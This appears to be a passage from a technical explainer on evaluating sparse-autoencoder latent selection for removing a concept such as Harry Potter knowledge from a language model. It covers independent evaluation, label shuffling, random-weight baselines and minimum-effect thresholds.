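The most important safeguard is to evaluate the final choice with a different kind of measure from the one used to make it. If the developer chose latents by their activations, the evaluation should use the model's answers. The evaluation measure should also differ from what training rewards. SCALPEL's selectivity score, for example, can rise simply because its training loss rewards the same pattern of activations. An independent evaluation can still be wrong, but it is less likely to share the errors that affected the selection.

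Testing the winning layer on new passages corrects for selection error. In the example with 26 layers, the layer would score about 1.4 instead of 2.8, and the lower score is an unbiased estimate. But the new test doesn't improve the choice of layer, and it can't reveal a flaw that the old and new passages share. A Hufflepuff detector will look just as pure on a new sample from the same books. The developer should therefore include Harry Potter passages without famous names and other fiction that mentions Harry Potter in passing.

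Shuffling the labels shows how high a score chance alone can produce. The developer randomly reassigns the labels "Harry Potter" and "other fiction", then repeats the entire search, including the choice of latents and of the best layer. Doing this 100 times gives 100 winning scores that can't reflect the concept. If the real winner scores 0.42 and 30 of the shuffled winners do at least as well, the result is no evidence of isolation. Shuffling only at the layer already chosen would be too lenient, because it leaves out the search that inflated the score. Shuffling whole books is also better than shuffling single passages, because passages from the same book share names and style.

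This test can't detect word detectors, because they really are connected with the label. For a different baseline, the developer takes a copy of the model with random weights, trains an SAE at the same layer with the same settings, and computes the same score. A random network has learned nothing about fiction, but its activations still depend on which words are in the text. If the two SAEs score about equally, the score may reflect only the vocabulary of the passages. Jang and colleagues cite earlier work in which SAEs extracted features from randomly initialised models, and on TPP such SAEs have outscored those trained on a real model. Each comparison requires training another SAE, so it makes sense to run it only for the shortlisted layers.

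Finally, requiring a minimum effect on the target excludes interventions that look selective only because they do nothing. When Farrell and colleagues set latents to zero to remove biology knowledge, the model's answers hardly changed, so a ranking by side effects alone would have put that intervention near the top. The minimum should cover every ability the developer wants to remove. To remove knowledge of Harry Potter, for example, the developer could require lower accuracy on multiple-choice questions and on questions that describe a character without naming him, as well as fewer mentions of Hogwarts in the model's own stories.
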